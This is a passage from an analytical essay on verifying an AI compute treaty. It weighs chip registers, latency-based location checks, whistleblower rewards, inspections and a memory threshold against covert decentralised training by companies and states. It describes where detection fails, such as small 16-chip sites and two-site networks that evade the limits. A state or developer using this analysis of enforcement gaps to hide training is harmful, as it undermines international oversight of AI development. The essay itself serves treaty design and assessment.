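A covert programme could probably manage with fewer researchers, since it could copy published methods and wouldn't have to build a product. Baker and colleagues also expect AI to take over some of the engineering, which would leave fewer people who could leak the secret. Technicians would be harder to replace, and a network of small sites needs more of them.

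### Rahman's ratings

Rahman rates how well six countermeasures would work against non-state actors and against states if governments adopted them. The ratings are his own judgements. The last column gives the burden each would place on everyone who isn't training a model across scattered sites.

| Countermeasure | Against non-state actors | Against states | Burden on others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caps on internet speed | High | Low | Extreme |
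| Monitoring of internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium |
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low |
| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low | Very low |
| Memory threshold of 1,280 GB | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Challenge inspections | Medium | Medium | Low |

He recommends the last four. None of the six gets a high rating against a state, so his case for the four depends on combining them. Suppose the registry, the memory threshold and inspections each had a 40 per cent chance of exposing a network, and whistleblowers had a 10 per cent chance. If they worked independently, a network would escape all four 19 per cent of the time. They wouldn't be independent against a state, though, because the same government would keep the national chip register, watch its own staff and decide how quickly inspectors got in.

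Baker and colleagues argue, however, that getting round a technical check usually takes people, any of whom could reveal the deception. How much this helps detection depends on how many people the state has to trust.

Capping internet speeds is impractical. Rahman's simulations show costs rising steeply on very slow connections, but a cap low enough to matter would have to apply to ordinary households too. It would also do little to restrict a government, which can connect its own sites as it likes.

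### Chip registers and location checks

A chip register would give every advanced chip an identity and record who holds it from manufacture to destruction. Ansari expects such registers to be feasible soon, since they need engineering but no fundamental research.

Location checks would test whether a chip is where it is registered. A server at a known place sends the chip a random message, which the chip signs with a secret key and sends back. Because no signal travels faster than light, the reply time puts an upper limit on the chip's distance from the server. Each millisecond of the round trip allows for at most 150 km, so a reply after 4 milliseconds means the chip is within 600 km. Repeating the test from several servers narrows the area. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years, and notes that H100s already contain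 hardware that could sign the replies.

Rahman writes that these checks would let inspectors find the sites of a hidden network, which seems optimistic. A delay measurement can show that a chip has left the country it was sold to, which is what enforcing export controls requires. But each millisecond of unexplained delay adds 150 km of uncertainty, so the measurement can't identify a room within a city. If a state used chips on its own territory, the measurement would look much the same whether they were in a declared data centre or a hidden site.

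Chips that stop responding would be more revealing. Rahman expects a large number of them to raise the alarm, though the few in a small network might not. Meta reported one hardware failure per 50,000 chip-hours while training Llama 3.1. At that rate, 1.16 million chips would have about 200,000 failures a year. If only one in a hundred ended with a scrapped chip, about 2,000 chips would stop responding every year for innocent reasons, nearly four times the number in the 34 sites. A register therefore needs inspectors to confirm what happens to chips at the end of their lives, as Baker and colleagues propose.

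Chips could also enforce the rules themselves. Under a scheme called offline licensing, a chip needs a regularly renewed licence and drops to about 1 per cent of its speed when the licence runs out. A related scheme lets chips communicate at high speed only within an approved group. This probably would not block the communication DiLoCo needs, although Rahman says it would. One version that Ansari describes allows nearly 1 gigabyte per second outside the group, about 80 times the 100 Mbps that his sites use.

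None of this exists on current hardware. Ansari cites an estimate that enforcement features would take 18 months to four years to develop, then about four more to spread widely. Nvidia shipped nearly 4 million data-centre chips of all types in 2023, and Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing that many H100s would cost $120 billion. Chips already in use would stay outside the scheme for years. Baker and colleagues also doubt that built-in security could resist a government that has the chips in its possession. Ansari worries more about a state compromising the design or manufacture of a whole batch than about tampering with individual chips, which is too slow to repeat on thousands of them.

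### Whistleblowers

In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission pays people who report financial crime 10 to 30 per cent of the resulting penalty. Rahman proposes extending this model to secret training runs, and notes that the US Senate has passed a bill that would apply it to the smuggling of AI chips. Rewards need no new technology, and they matter more as the number of people working on a secret run grows.

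Rewards work mainly where the state offering them can protect the person who claims them. A programme run from Washington can't easily reach an engineer at a secret site in another country, so Rahman rates its effectiveness as high against non-state actors but low against states. Baker and colleagues also call its effectiveness unclear. The people involved might be few, loyal and closely watched.

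MIRI's summary of the same research is far more confident that whistleblowers would expose a hidden network. It lists them among the main ways of finding one and concludes that it would be impossible to guarantee that no technician talked. That conclusion assumes a network of tens of thousands of sites, but the largest network in Rahman's results has 4,706, and two sites are enough to break the draft treaty's limit. The argument is somewhat persuasive for a very large network, even one run by a state. For a network that a small, vetted team could maintain, Rahman's low rating is more plausible.

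Baker and colleagues suggest two ways to make reporting easier. Inspectors could regularly meet staff in person, so that anyone could report a violation without having to seek out an inspector, and staff could see some of the claims their employer had made to inspectors. Both measures need the host government's cooperation and would reach only people whose jobs it had disclosed, so they would miss staff at an undeclared site.

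Spying doesn't require the cooperation of the country being watched. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries aren't secretly building nuclear weapons, has often learned of violations from national intelligence services, according to Baker and colleagues. The United States and China could each watch the other this way. Smaller countries would have to trust one of them to do it.

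### Inspections

In a challenge inspection, inspectors visit a suspected site at short notice. Rahman cites the nuclear inspections that the United States and Russia agreed to allow each other, up to 18 a year. Ansari classifies physical inspections as possible today, though they require many staff and don't provide continuous monitoring.

Inspections are weak when inspectors don't know where to look. Suppose a country had 10,000 places that could house such a site and 34 of them did. Inspectors who visited 18 at random each year would have only about a 12 per cent chance of finding one in two years. A real country has far more candidate buildings. A single visit could be enough if a tip from an employee or a gap in the chip register showed inspectors where to go. Inspections are therefore mainly useful for confirming suspicions raised by other measures. Baker and colleagues similarly list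 inspections for undeclared clusters as a supplement, partly because spreading out training makes inspections less effective. They expect whistleblowers and chip tracing to hold up better.

### The memory threshold

The draft treaty originally measured clusters only by speed. MIRI now proposes to cover any cluster with more speed or more fast memory than 16 H100s, which have 1,280 GB. The change matters because some chips have much more memory for their speed than the H100. The last column below shows how many of each chip an unregistered cluster could contain under both limits.

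| Chip | Most chips under the speed limit | Their combined memory | Most chips under both limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 16 | 1,280 GB | 16 |
| Nvidia GH200 | 16 | 2,304 GB | 8 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 26 | 3,328 GB | 10 |
| Nvidia A100 (80 GB) | 50 | 4,000 GB | 16 |

Rahman estimates that an unregistered site within both limits could hold a model of at most about 91 billion parameters. Training a model of that size efficiently, at 20 tokens per parameter, takes about 10^24 FLOP, which is where the draft treaty's ban begins. A network of unregistered sites could put more compute into the model, but with diminishing returns. In Rahman's simulation of 23 such sites on 300 Mbps lines, the model trains on 15 times the efficient amount of text, so its 10^25 FLOP of equivalent compute is worth only 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP.

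The alternative is to split each copy of the model across several sites, but this requires heavy network traffic between them, and a copy stops whenever one of its sites drops out.

Rahman's paper and MIRI's earlier post both estimate about five times as many sites under the threshold, but the cost rises by roughly 50 per cent in the paper and nearly doubles in the post. The paper's figure is probably better, since the post summarised the research before publication. The extra sites may matter more than the added cost, because each needs premises and technicians. In the illustration above, increasing the number of sites from 34 to 170 would raise the chance of at least one discovery from 50 to 97 per cent at the higher risk per site, and from 7 to 29 per cent at the lower.

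The threshold doesn't cover networks of 16-H100 sites, which in Rahman's results are the cheapest way to reach 10^25 FLOP on lines of 300 Mbps or faster. It therefore makes larger violations harder on slow lines, but the smallest violation, which uses two sites, costs the same as before. The threshold would be a small burden on honest users. A standard server with eight H100s has 640 GB of memory, half the limit, and film-rendering studios mostly use chips with a different kind of memory, which doesn't count toward the limit.

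### Do the reassuring arguments apply to states?

In 2025, Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* quoted two researchers, Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who thought fears about decentralized training were overstated. Only about a dozen companies own enough chips to train a frontier model, even across several sites, and governments can track their purchases. Cloud companies know who rents large amounts of computing from them. Sites big enough to matter would be hard to hide, and linking them would require visible construction of fibre lines.

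This is a good argument about companies training frontier models, but it applies much less to a state, because the government that is supposed to follow the purchases would be making them. The point about fibre also assumes far heavier traffic between sites than DiLoCo needs. The argument about scale does apply to a state, since even the 4,706-site network falls far short of the frontier. But enforcing a treaty that bans runs above 10^24 FLOP requires detecting projects much smaller than frontier runs. Transformer also warns that reinforcement learning, which needs less communication, could weaken the argument even for companies.

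Epoch AI thinks decentralised training limits what regulation can reach. It doubts that such projects can gather enough chips, but this doubt doesn't apply to a state, which is limited by how many chips it can keep from being counted.

Kryś and colleagues sort the risks by type but don't estimate how likely evasion is. Some of the risks apply to states more than others. One is that a developer could split a run across several cloud companies so that no company sees enough to report it. This is mainly a risk from firms, but a state could also rent chips abroad. Ansari reports that software can recognise AI training from cluster data with 95 per cent accuracy when the customer isn't trying to hide it, but does worse when several providers share the run. Companies would therefore have to share records to detect a split run. Another risk is that nobody could switch off a network that has no controller.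 A state could switch off its own network, so other governments could press it to do so once they had found the network. The risk that matters most for a treaty is that sites become harder to detect.

Baker, Heim and colleagues consider states that are determined to cheat. They describe six layers of verification, each of which could in principle check compliance by itself: security features in chips, two kinds of monitoring device attached to chips, whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence work. They conclude that states could eventually become confident in one another's compliance if research solves a long list of technical problems. The monitoring devices only work on chips that inspectors have already located. For hidden chips, that leaves tracing chips from the factory, the three layers that rely on people and, on future hardware, chips that refuse to run without permission.

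Baker and colleagues also set out to verify only projects that use thousands of advanced chips for months. The 34-site network has 544 chips and the 101-site network about 1,600, so their optimism doesn't necessarily apply to a treaty as strict as the one by Scher and colleagues. A looser treaty, aimed only at frontier models, would be easier to verify because a violator would have to hide far more chips.

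Rahman has the most direct answer to the problem of small sites. He considers current countermeasures insufficient but thinks that a combination of chip tracking, memory limits, whistleblowers, inspections and ordinary intelligence work would restore the ability to find hidden networks. His ratings support that for companies, but for states they support only the weaker claim that the measures raise the cost and risk of a large network. His conclusion that AI governance could continue "without loopholes" goes too far, since he rates none of his measures above medium against a state and the smallest illegal network needs only two sites.
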